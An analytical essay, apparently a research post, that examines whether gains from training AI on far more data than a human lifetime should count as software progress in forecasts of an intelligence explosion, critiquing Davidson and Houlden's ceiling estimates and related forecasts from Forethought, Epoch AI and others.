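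Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace overtraining to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate as training goes on. This leaves the network in a state where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. They also fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at various learning rates. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. If this explanation is right, overtraining is at least partly a fault in the training schedule, which developers can correct, and is weak evidence of how much experience a network can use.

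Overtraining poses little risk to the gain from a better split, because a balanced network is trained on far fewer than 2,500 tokens per parameter. It matters more to developers who make a network much smaller than the balanced size to save compute when running it.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity may be one reason people stop improving, and artificial networks can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained Transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, on a repeating cycle of eight languages. Each language got 5 billion tokens per cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each network on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned.

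At first, practice with other languages helped the larger networks learn Vietnamese, but every network eventually began to learn it more slowly. The smallest ones declined right after the first cycle. The network with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh, when it had seen 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. Mixing the languages delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, a network with 27 million parameters was worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

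Larger networks last longer, though not in proportion to their size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the formula

T = 1.3e-5 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. This gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a network with a billion parameters, not far from where Springer and colleagues found harm in OLMo-1B, and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For the network with 33 billion parameters it gives about 32 trillion tokens, ten times as many as that network would learn from in the Chinchilla calculation. A Transformer as large as the brain would last for nearly 800 million years at one data point a second. An extrapolation from 314 million parameters to 100 trillion isn't worth much, but these results give no reason to expect a large Transformer to lose plasticity within a few thousand years of experience.

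The causes of plasticity loss are still unclear. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter network, more than 95% of the units had become almost inactive, but the 12-million-parameter network lost more plasticity without a similar rise in inactive units. Until researchers know the cause, they can't say whether a new kind of network, such as one that learned the way the brain does, would have the same problem.

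### Long reinforcement-learning runs

Research skill may depend more on practice than on reading, and AI systems get their practice mainly through reinforcement learning. There is clearer evidence of a plateau here. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip. After every 100 of the run's 7,400 steps, they measured how often the model solved problems that they had kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

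R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B determines how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted those from the next 50,000.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that B, which sets how steeply performance rises with compute, is about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, the model gets about 80% of the possible gain by twice C_mid, the compute at which it gets half, and about 99% by ten times C_mid. Training a thousand times longer than that would add at most the remaining 1%.

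However, each ceiling applies only to a particular method, network and set of problems. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A much larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. The bigger network helped more than extra reinforcement learning did, which counts against moving compute from network size to experience.

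The plateau may also be partly due to the model repeating the same 52,000 or so problems. A student who did that would also need new ones to keep improving. OpenAI Five, whose opponents improved along with it, still got much better between 10,000 and 45,000 years of play.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only at a late stage that most runs never reach. Until then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-shaped curve. Both give reliable predictions for maths up to about twice the compute in the fitted data, and less reliable ones for coding and planning. A forecast about training for a thousand times as long extrapolates 500 times further than that. At that distance the S-curve is flat, while the straight line keeps rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The line must bend eventually,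 since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but existing runs can't show where.

### How far repeated data can go

The amount of extra data needed depends on the developer's goal. To match a thirty-year-old with as little compute as possible, the balanced network in the Chinchilla calculation needs 8.4 times as many data points as the person had. To get the best result from a lifetime's compute, it needs about 3,000 times as many.

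Three trillion tokens is less than a tenth of DeepSeek's training set, so text on that scale already exists. But the hypothetical AI researcher that takes 1e28 FLOP to train would need about 180 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute for training on it grows fourfold a year. At 3% a year, web text would take 78 years to grow tenfold.

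Developers can use the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, from 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated what this is worth with the formula

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is about 15. Four passes over a text are then worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text as one pass, so repetition loses little at first. However many times the developer repeats the data, though, its value never exceeds about 16 times the original.

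Later studies found that repeating the training text many times can make a model worse, because it starts to memorise the text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the data. The damage grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller data sets.

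In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared the value of repeated and fresh training data for networks of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves predicted the best result for a network of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, any extra compute made the predicted result worse, whether it went to a larger network or to more passes.

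Better training settings can prevent much of this damage. Kim and colleagues trained networks on 200 million tokens, Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads before adulthood. They increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Larger networks then kept giving better results. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks (an ensemble) helped further. They estimate by extrapolation that, with unlimited compute, the two methods together would match the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much data. The gain was larger when they trained an existing model further on maths, where using their methods on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

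*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods with limited compute. On 100 million tokens, the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 1e19 FLOP and then got worse. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Training a balanced network once through 100 million tokens would take only about 3e15 FLOP, so the last result took roughly 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute than an ordinary run on the same text.

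Repetition and ensembles can therefore make a data set as useful as one perhaps 5 to 20 times its size. That might be enough to cover the 8.4-fold increase, but it is far less than 3,000-fold.

When data is scarce, the best split of compute also shifts toward a larger network trained for fewer passes, which is closer to the brain's split. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the best model under the Chinchilla law has 700 million parameters and is trained for ten passes. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which is about 0.7 tokens per parameter even counting repeats. They trained both models, and theirs was clearly better. If the experience that makes a good researcher is scarce, a developer may also do better with a very large network and little data than with the balanced split recommended in the undertraining argument.

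### What generated data does to the saving

Developers can also have AI systems generate new training data, but this takes compute. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so generating data with a model the same size as the one being trained adds about a third to the training compute. The addition is larger if the generating model is bigger or if the developer discards most of its output.

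Suppose generating a token takes g times as much compute as learning from it. If the developer generates all the data, the usual 6 × N × D FLOP for a training run becomes

6 × N × D × (1 + g).

The ratio is 10 if the model that generates the training text is 30 times as large as the model trained on it, or if the two are the same size and the developer keeps one of every 30 tokens generated. The table shows how much would remain of the gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden calculated.

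| Compute to generate a token, relative to learning from it | All data generated | Half generated | A tenth generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 OOMs (16,000-fold) | 4.3 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| 10 | 3.5 OOMs (2,900-fold) | 3.7 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
| 100 | 2.5 OOMs (310-fold) | 2.8 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs |

Repetition also helps here. If the developer trains on each generated token four times, a ratio of 100 leaves 3.1 OOMs instead of 2.5.

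But the ratio could be far above 100. In the Chinchilla calculation, the network that matches the brain has only 255 million parameters. If a brain-sized network had to write the small network's 8.4 billion training tokens, each token would take 2e14 FLOP, about 130,000 times as much as the small network needs to learn from it. The total of 1.7e24 FLOP is nearly three times the 6e23 that the brain uses by the same formula, so the saving would disappear. A developer could spread this compute over many training runs, and with a hundred runs on the same data, the saving would be about 36-fold per run.

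Experience of AI research could take especially large amounts of compute to generate, because much of it comes from experiments. Suppose an experiment takes 1e18 FLOP and produces a record of 10,000 tokens. Generating each token then takes 1e14 FLOP, about 500 times as much as a network with 33 billion parameters uses to learn from it. If all the training data took this much compute to generate, 1.8 of the 4.5 OOMs would remain.

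Davidson and Houlden write in a footnote that their model should probably treat synthetic data as a way to increase effective compute, because it gives better capabilities from a fixed supply of compute. This is right if the compute for generating the data comes out of the same fixed budget and the result is better than spending the whole budget on training with existing data. If generating the data takes 10 times as much compute as training on it, and the developer uses no other data, generation takes up ten-elevenths of the budget. The new data then has to make training 11 times as efficient to break even. If the developer generates the data on extra chips, or leaves that work out of the training total, some of the apparent software gain comes from using more compute.

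Davidson and Houlden acknowledge part of the problem. Their forecast assumes that capabilities will keep rising with effective compute as they have in the past, which they call arguably aggressive because developers may now have to use a lot of compute to generate good data.

### Whether a lack of data would stop an explosion

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) argues that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating. It distinguishes the quantity of data (more examples of a kind the developer already has) from its quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and its coverage (examples of skills and knowledge that are missing altogether).

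Forethought expects problems with the quality and coverage of training data to delay the explosion somewhat. Developers improve their data by paying human experts and by building exercises around human-written software. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Coverage will suffer when automated researchers invent new techniques. Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, but a newly invented technique will have no such material. AI systems can write it, but this takes compute, and models often learn less from it than from human work. Forethought would still be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

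The paper predicts that progress will keep accelerating, because the problems should make every step harder by about the same proportion. In its example, without a data shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a shortage, these stages might take six months and one and a half months.

The argument works only if the extra difficulty stays roughly constant. If each step required more generated data than the last, or data that took more compute to produce, the delay would grow. With the median values from Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software initially takes 3.4% less time than the one before. The delay would cancel this speedup if it grew by 3.5% with every doubling, or only about 40% over a thousandfold improvement in software. Some evidence supports Forethought's position, since data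 in many areas is already close to the level of top experts and progress there plausibly hasn't slowed.

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem, because better software means getting the same capabilities from less compute and data. In a footnote, it adds that a developer can't keep increasing the amount of data by orders of magnitude while training compute stays fixed. It says one large increase could be possible if developers learn to reward each step of an AI system's work instead of only the final result.

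This is hard to reconcile with a large gain from longer training, which Davidson and Houlden list under the heading of too little data. At fixed compute, a developer can train on thousands of times more data only by shrinking the network, and can do that only once. AI developers already balance their compute between network size and data, so the gain would become available again only with a new learning method that at first needed a brain-sized network.

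Even then, the developer would have to get the extra experience. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, an AI company would have 300 years of experience within four months. Taken at face value, that is more than the 250 years the small balanced network needs to match a person. Making the best use of a lifetime's compute takes more than 90,000 years of experience, which would require nearly 300,000 people for the same four months, or over four times as many if they recorded only their working hours. Accounting and nursing employ that many people, but frontier AI research doesn't, and no human researcher has experience of techniques that AI systems have yet to invent. The developer would therefore have to generate most of the extra experience of AI research, using compute it also needs for experiments and for running its automated researchers.

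## How published estimates treat training duration

Several forecasters have estimated how far AI software could improve, but only Davidson and Houlden estimate how much of the improvement could come from longer training. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) lists how little training the brain gets among the reasons software could go beyond human learning, but doesn't quantify it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the note's total in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and don't mention training duration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an amount of data but doesn't estimate a gain in efficiency.

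Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, caps software efficiency. Its appendix also includes Davidson's 2023 comparison with the brain. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes several kinds of ceiling but does not estimate how high any of them is.

| Estimate | Starting point | OOMs up to human learning | OOMs beyond it | Total OOMs | Longer training |
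|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson in 2023, as reported by Epoch AI | AI trained with 1e36 FLOP | 12 | None given | 12 | Not mentioned |
| Forethought | AI trained with 1e29 FLOP | 5 | 4–10 | 9–15 | Software, no number |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI trained with 1e29 FLOP | 5 | About 7 | About 12 | Not mentioned |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | AI trained with 1e29 FLOP | 5 | "Far beyond" 1 | None given | Software, 10,000 times a lifetime's data |
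| Epoch AI | Software at the start of 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | 5 (range 1.7–8) | Not mentioned |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI trained with 1e28 FLOP | 2–6 | 4–10 | 6–16 | Software, 1–5 OOMs |
| Ord | Any | None given | None given | None given | Not mentioned |

Everyone in the table who mentions longer training counts it as software, and nobody treats it as extra compute.

The totals are hard to compare because they measure progress from different starting points. A hypothetical AI system that takes 1e29 FLOP to train is one OOM further from human learning than one that takes 1e28. Epoch AI starts from the software of early 2025, so its cap also includes the progress between then and the first fully automated researchers. Even so, its central figure of 5 OOMs is below Davidson and Houlden's range for progress after those researchers arrive.

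The close agreement between the figures from Forethought is weak evidence that they are right, because all three totals depend on the same list of possible gains. The research note takes its 4–10 OOMs beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, citing their work more than four months before their paper came out. Davidson and colleagues then use the middle of that range.

### Seven gains beyond the brain

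Davidson and Houlden divide the room for improvement beyond human learning into seven gains:

- Longer training: 10 to 100,000 times (1–5 OOMs)
- Studying only relevant material: 3 to 10 times (0.5–1 OOM)
- Better material: 3 to 300 times (0.5–2.5 OOMs)
- Freedom from the brain's physical constraints: 3 to 100 times (0.5–2 OOMs)
- Extending the differences that make some people more able than others: 3 to 10 times (0.5–1 OOM)
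- A fundamentally better learning algorithm: 3 to 30 times (0.5–1.5 OOMs)
- Better coordination between copies: 3 to 10 times (0.5–1 OOM)

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and the inability to reuse the same set of connection strengths in different places, which Transformers do constantly. Copies of an AI system would coordinate better than people by sharing their internal states directly, whereas people have to put their thoughts into words.

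The seven gains multiply together, so their OOMs add up to a total of 4 to 14. Longer training has the widest range, spanning 4 OOMs, and better material has the next widest, spanning 2. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range of OOMs, longer training accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the total. On the same assumptions, the total averages 9 OOMs and has a 90% chance of lying between about 6.7 and 11.3.

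Davidson and Houlden keep the bottom of the range at 4 but lower the top from 14 to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap.

### A sum of 12 that should have been 14

The paper originally gave the sum as 4 to 12 OOMs. After Davidson posted it online, a reader added up the seven upper bounds and got 14. Davidson agreed and corrected the sum, but kept the final figure of 10. The reasons for lowering the top of the range also stayed the same, although the reduction had grown from 2 OOMs (a factor of 100) to 4 (a factor of 10,000). The 10 is evidently a judgement about what total is believable, not an estimate based on the overlap.

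Davidson and Houlden don't say which gains they reduced, so it is unclear how much of the final range comes from longer training. Longer training contributes up to 3.6 OOMs if they reduced every gain in proportion, but at most 1 OOM if they applied the whole reduction to it.

Some reduction for overlap seems reasonable. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to language-model training, the total gain in OOMs was only about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains. Applying the same fraction to the seven gains would reduce the top of the range from 14 to 9.4, close to the published 10. But it would also reduce the bottom from 4 to 2.7, since overlap is as much of a problem there. Both reduced figures rely on one experiment with small language models, which is weak evidence.

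Davidson and Houlden don't specify a baseline, and under the Chinchilla law the baseline determines whether the gains from better material overlap with those from a better split between network size and data. Suppose better and more relevant material makes each data point worth 3,000 ordinary ones, the product of the top ends of the ranges for quality and relevance. A network with the best split then needs a 3,000th of the data points, and a 3,000th of the compute, to reach the same loss. This is true whatever split the brain uses, so the gains from material and split multiply in full. They do overlap if the baseline is a brain that simply lives longer. A better split is then worth 2.6 OOMs and better material 3.5, but together they are worth 4.6 rather than 6.1.

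The same reader also doubted that 14 OOMs was extreme for a limit that assumes arbitrarily advanced technology. The cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, while the seven gains start from the brain. For comparison, Davidson calculated how far the energy efficiency of computing could rise above the brain's. The brain performs about 5e13 FLOP per joule, assuming 1e15 FLOP per second and 20 watts. The physical limit for ordinary (irreversible) computing is around 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6 OOMs higher. This hardware limit is weak evidence about learning algorithms, but it shows that a mature technology can still have several OOMs of improvement left.

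As historical evidence for caution, Davidson and Houlden had cited Epoch AI, which found that the training efficiency of GPT-2-level models rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains over any period. The reader pointed out that this finding measures how far compute can fall at fixed performance, while the 4–14 OOMs refer to better performance at fixed compute. Davidson accepted that this weakened the case against a high ceiling.

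### Why the ranges stop where they do

Another reader asked why the ranges weren't far larger. The paper estimated a 3- to 30-fold gain from a fundamentally better learning algorithm, but the reader saw nothing in it that ruled out a gain of 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Known physical limits hardly constrain the number. The reader asked the same about the 300-fold upper bound for better material, and worried that people would take the paper's equations and simulations as a sign that its inputs were well supported.

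Davidson largely agreed about the learning algorithm and called that item especially ungrounded. It was meant to cover every other possible improvement. A reviewer had pointed out that such improvements might exist, and leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. Davidson added warnings about guesswork to the paper and said that a week of research and interviews could improve the estimates substantially.

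But Davidson also argued that the list contains some real evidence, because readers can see roughly where several of the numbers come from, such as those for longer training, the share of relevant material and the differences between people. For relevant material, Davidson and Houlden reason that a person can do at most 8 hours of focused study a day, while an AI system could do 24, which gives a factor of 3. For differences between people, they estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning is worth about 30 IQ points. An increase of 100 points would then take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10.

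This defence works quite well for longer training, because the Chinchilla calculation limits the possible gain. If the brain has 1e14 synapses, the formula gives a millionfold gain only if a person gets no more than one data point every 40 seconds. Hardly anyone would accept so low a rate, so there is an answer to the critic's "why not 3 million?" for longer training, though not for the learning algorithm.

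The reasoning behind the upper end is visible, which also makes it easier to test, and the tests count against it. The calculation predicts that a network with 255 million parameters should match an adult, and it implies that humans gained almost nothing from evolving a larger brain than chimpanzees. There is no visible reasoning for setting the lower end at 10 rather than 1, so the critic's objection applies to longer training too, though mainly at that end of the range.

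### The estimates from March 2025

Forethought's research note adds the 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between a hypothetical GPT-6 and human learning to the 4–10 OOMs beyond human learning, for a total of 9–15 OOMs with a midpoint of 12. This total covers only training efficiency, and according to the note, other kinds of software improvement should raise it somewhat. Davidson and colleagues give about 12 in their main text and about 13 in their summary, without explaining the difference.

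The note also estimates how far hardware could improve. Better chip technology could add about 6 OOMs if it approached the physical limit for ordinary computing. Making more chips could add about 5 OOMs on Earth, but AI chips would then use 300,000 times as much energy, mostly from solar panels covering a good part of the planet. At the top of the range, longer training would add nearly as much as making more chips.

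If longer training counted as extra compute, the gain would belong to a different part of the forecast. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip design, or chip production. They expect the software loop to run fastest, because its main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. Printing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building factories takes years. A developer who needed more chips to train for longer would have to wait for these slower loops and would need the help of chip makers in several countries, whereas a software explosion could happen inside one company. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss this issue, because they give the 7 orders of magnitude beyond human learning as a single number.

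In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call human brains "drastically undertrained". They write that the best use of compute would involve about 10,000 times as much data as a person gets in a lifetime, if the trade-offs found in AI systems also apply to brains. They don't say whether the network would stay the same size. Giving a brain-sized network 20 data points per synapse would take 2 million times a lifetime's data. By the Chinchilla law, making the best use of a lifetime's compute would take a much smaller network and about 3,000 times a lifetime's data. That is closer to 10,000, so MacAskill and Moorhouse are probably assuming a fixed compute budget.

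MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the best learning methods, on equally powerful hardware, would probably be far more than 10 times as efficient as a brain. They don't treat the extra data as a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency.

Their forecast doesn't need much more than that. In their rapid scenario, AI-driven software research multiplies effective training compute by a million within a decade. If that research started with their hypothetical GPT-6, AI training would match human learning after the first factor of 100,000, and only a factor of 10 would have to come from surpassing it. Better training material or a better algorithm could plausibly supply that factor of 10, so the scenario could still hold if longer training contributed nothing.

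### Epoch AI's cap and the older comparison with the brain

Epoch AI measures software by how many effective operations a developer gets from each physical one, and sets the level at the start of 2025 to 1. The appendix gives the maximum level as 1e5 in the text but 1e4 in the parameter table. Epoch AI calls the maximum highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 1e8. It considers three rough arguments and doesn't mention training beyond a human lifetime in any of them.

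One argument starts from a theoretical result on the number of parameters a network needs in order to fit data smoothly. Epoch AI applies it to ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into about 1,000 classes. If the images vary along roughly 40 dimensions, a network might need only 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 parameters. Each photograph could contribute about 400 data points with better algorithms, so training would take

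6 × 40,000 × (1,000 × 400) ≈ 1e11 FLOP.

A leading model on this test took 4e21 FLOP, which suggests that about 10 OOMs of improvement are possible. The calculation assumes extremely short training, with 400 data points for each of 1,000 classes, equivalent to one photograph per class. Such a method would learn from far less data than current systems do. Davidson and Houlden have the opposite kind of method in mind for longer training.

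Another argument extends the recent trend. Algorithms for language and vision improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 OOMs are more likely than not. The chosen cap of 1e5, or 5 OOMs, is much closer to this than to the other two results. At 0.4 OOMs a year, software would take more than 12 years to improve by 5 OOMs. But Epoch AI's 2026 review estimates that software improves about tenfold (1 OOM) a year, which would bring it to the cap by the start of 2030. This newer rate is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, either the cap looks too low or progress will have to slow down soon.

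The remaining argument compares AI with the brain. According to Epoch AI, Davidson's median estimate in 2023 for training human-level AI was 1e36 FLOP. That is 12 orders of magnitude more than the 1e24 FLOP Cotra estimated for human lifetime learning in 2020. Human learning is the end point of this comparison, so it doesn't matter whether the brain is undertrained.

Two years later, Davidson and Houlden assumed that an automated AI researcher would take 1e28 FLOP to train, which put AI only 4 OOMs behind human learning. They also added 4–10 OOMs for improvement beyond human learning, so the middle of their full range is 11 OOMs, close to the 12 from the older comparison. All of the older total came from matching human learning, a process known to exist, while most of the newer total depends on beating it. The treatment of longer training therefore matters much more than it did in 2023.

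Epoch AI reasonably leaves out training duration because its cap applies to the current approach to deep learning, in which developers had already balanced network size and data by the start of 2025.

### Forecasts without a numerical ceiling

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland use another method in their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecast relies less on estimates of the returns to software research and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI. Longer training could affect such a forecast by changing those time estimates.

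The forecast still implies a minimum for how far software can improve. By Davidson's rough conversion, its median case fits about 6 years of recent AI progress into 8 months, and perhaps 10 years into 13 months. Ten years of recent progress is about 10 OOMs, and very little of that could come from new chips in 13 months. If the conversion is right, software would have to be able to improve by at least 9 or 10 OOMs beyond the first automated researchers, which is near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range.

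At the other extreme, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, according to Davidson and Houlden. If Erdil and Barnett are right, progress would stop so far below the ceiling that the ceiling's exact level would hardly matter.

Ord explains how progress might stop early. Even a perfect reasoner would have limits, since it would still need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems. A lower limit is the most intelligence that anyone could get from a given amount of resources. Current kinds of chips and algorithms each have still lower limits. Training data may also run out of the information needed for some skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words. Progress may also stall because of a weakness in the AI system that started it.

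The effective limits in Davidson and Houlden correspond most closely to the limit on how much intelligence given resources can produce, with hardware held fixed. A better split between network size and data would bring a developer closer to that limit. But that split requires more data, so the developer might not get the gain if progress stopped at the data ceiling first. The published totals include the whole gain from longer training, regardless of which ceiling comes first.

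Ord focuses mainly on generation time, the time AI takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop and produce a better successor. Ord shows that no feedback process can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date, unless its generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. This is another reason to distinguish the two kinds of longer training. If a leading model takes three months to train, training the same network on ten times as much data with the same chips would take two and a half years, making each cycle much slower. Training a smaller network on more data with the same compute would take about as long as before.

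### Whether developers have already used the gain

AI developers already train models on far more data than any person encounters, so they don't have the brain's imbalance between size and training data to correct. For example, DeepSeek's larger model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 670 counting only the parameters active for each token.

Davidson and Houlden's total excludes the efficiency that developers have already gained by balancing data and parameters in training. Suppose developers instead gave AI systems as little data per parameter as the brain gets, and that this made training 4.5 OOMs less efficient, as it supposedly does for people. An automated researcher would then take about 3e32 FLOP to train instead of 1e28, and the gap between AI training and human learning would be 8.5 OOMs instead of 4. The gap is only 4 OOMs because developers have already avoided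 the other 4.5.

AI training is 4 OOMs behind human learning, even though AI training has a good split between network size and data and human learning has (on this account) a very poor one. With an equally good split, human learning would still be ahead by 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 OOMs. Developers can close that gap only with better learning methods, because giving current networks more data won't reduce it any further.

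Even if a future method learned as efficiently as the brain, the gain from longer training might never appear as a separate step. A developer who kept adjusting the split between network size and training data while improving the learning method would see one series of algorithmic improvements, with no sudden gain of several orders of magnitude from longer training. The gain would be a separate step only if someone first built a brain-sized network that learned from a lifetime's data, and then found that a smaller network trained on more data did just as well. Gwern suspects that the brain's method may work only in a very large network. If so, the smaller network would not do as well, and the gain would be zero.

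A software intelligence explosion could also end before the gain from longer training became relevant. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, rapid software progress slows after about 3 orders of magnitude. Starting from their hypothetical model, AI training would then still be 2 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. In that case, the gain from longer training could affect the forecast only by raising the assumed ceiling, and therefore the returns to research before that ceiling is reached.

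## What the choice does to forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Counting longer training as software raises the ceiling on software progress in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. This hardly changes their forecast of a moderate intelligence explosion but matters much more for an extreme one. The ceiling also affects their estimate of r, the returns to software research, and therefore whether progress accelerates at all.

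### How the ceiling enters the forecast

The simulation advances one software doubling at a time. After each doubling, two rules set the values for the next one, so that r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r / number of doublings from start to ceiling)

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that ASARA makes doubling 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. At 8 times the speed, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

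They also assume that software and compute have each contributed half of recent AI progress. A year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight software doublings. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs beyond ASARA, which they treat as 6 to 16 years of overall progress. The midpoint, 11 years, equals 88 software doublings.

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. In about 60% of runs, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% they produce at least ten. About 40% of runs reach three years of progress within four months, and about 10% reach ten. Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as it is now and could be 10 times as fast, but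 won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

With every input at its middle value, the rules give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. This figure and the similar ones below follow from the published rules but do not appear in the paper.

### Lowering the ceiling alone

If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 years of progress away, acceleration ends after a sixth of that distance, or about 1.8 years of progress. If a forecaster removes 3 OOMs, the middle of the range for longer training, the ceiling is 8 years of progress away and acceleration ends after about 1.3 years of progress.

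Progress in the first year falls only slightly, from 4.4 years' worth to about 3.9, because most of it comes from the initial eightfold speed-up and software is only halfway to the lower ceiling when the year ends.

A ceiling 8 years away rules out ten years of progress. One reader of the paper used the online version of the model to see what limits the ten-year result. Without a ceiling, the chance of ten years of progress in one year was about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. With r fixed at 3.6, the top of its range, the chance was again about 60%, roughly the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away. When r kept its starting value all the way to the ceiling, the chance was 33%, close to the product of those two chances. The published figure is lower because r declines on the way to the ceiling. The reader found that this decline lowers the chance of three years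 of progress by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

After the same reader questioned the upper limit on gains beyond the brain, Davidson tested raising it from 10 to 16 OOMs. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, from about 15%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

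Davidson thought 16 OOMs was too high but a reasonable value to use. The test raises the top of the range by 6 OOMs, and longer training could add at most 5, so the test gives a fair idea of how much the ceiling matters by itself. As Davidson described it, the test changed only the ceiling, not the starting value of r.

Removing longer training could have a larger effect on the ten-year result than the test suggests. If the whole range for the ceiling moves down by 3 OOMs, to between 3 and 13 OOMs, the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away falls from 60% to 30%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year should then fall by at least half.

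But 3 OOMs may be too much to remove, because Davidson and Houlden had already cut the top of their range for gains beyond the brain from 14 OOMs to 10. Without longer training, the remaining six gains add up to 3–9 OOMs if nothing is subtracted for overlap, 1 OOM below the published 4–10 at each end. A forecaster who thinks 9 is believable would lower the ceiling by just 1 OOM, and the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away would still be 50%.

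### The ceiling's effect on the starting value of r

Davidson and Houlden estimate r in several steps, the last of which depends on the distance to the ceiling. They start from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 to account for losing the easy discoveries that researchers have made at each new scale of hardware.

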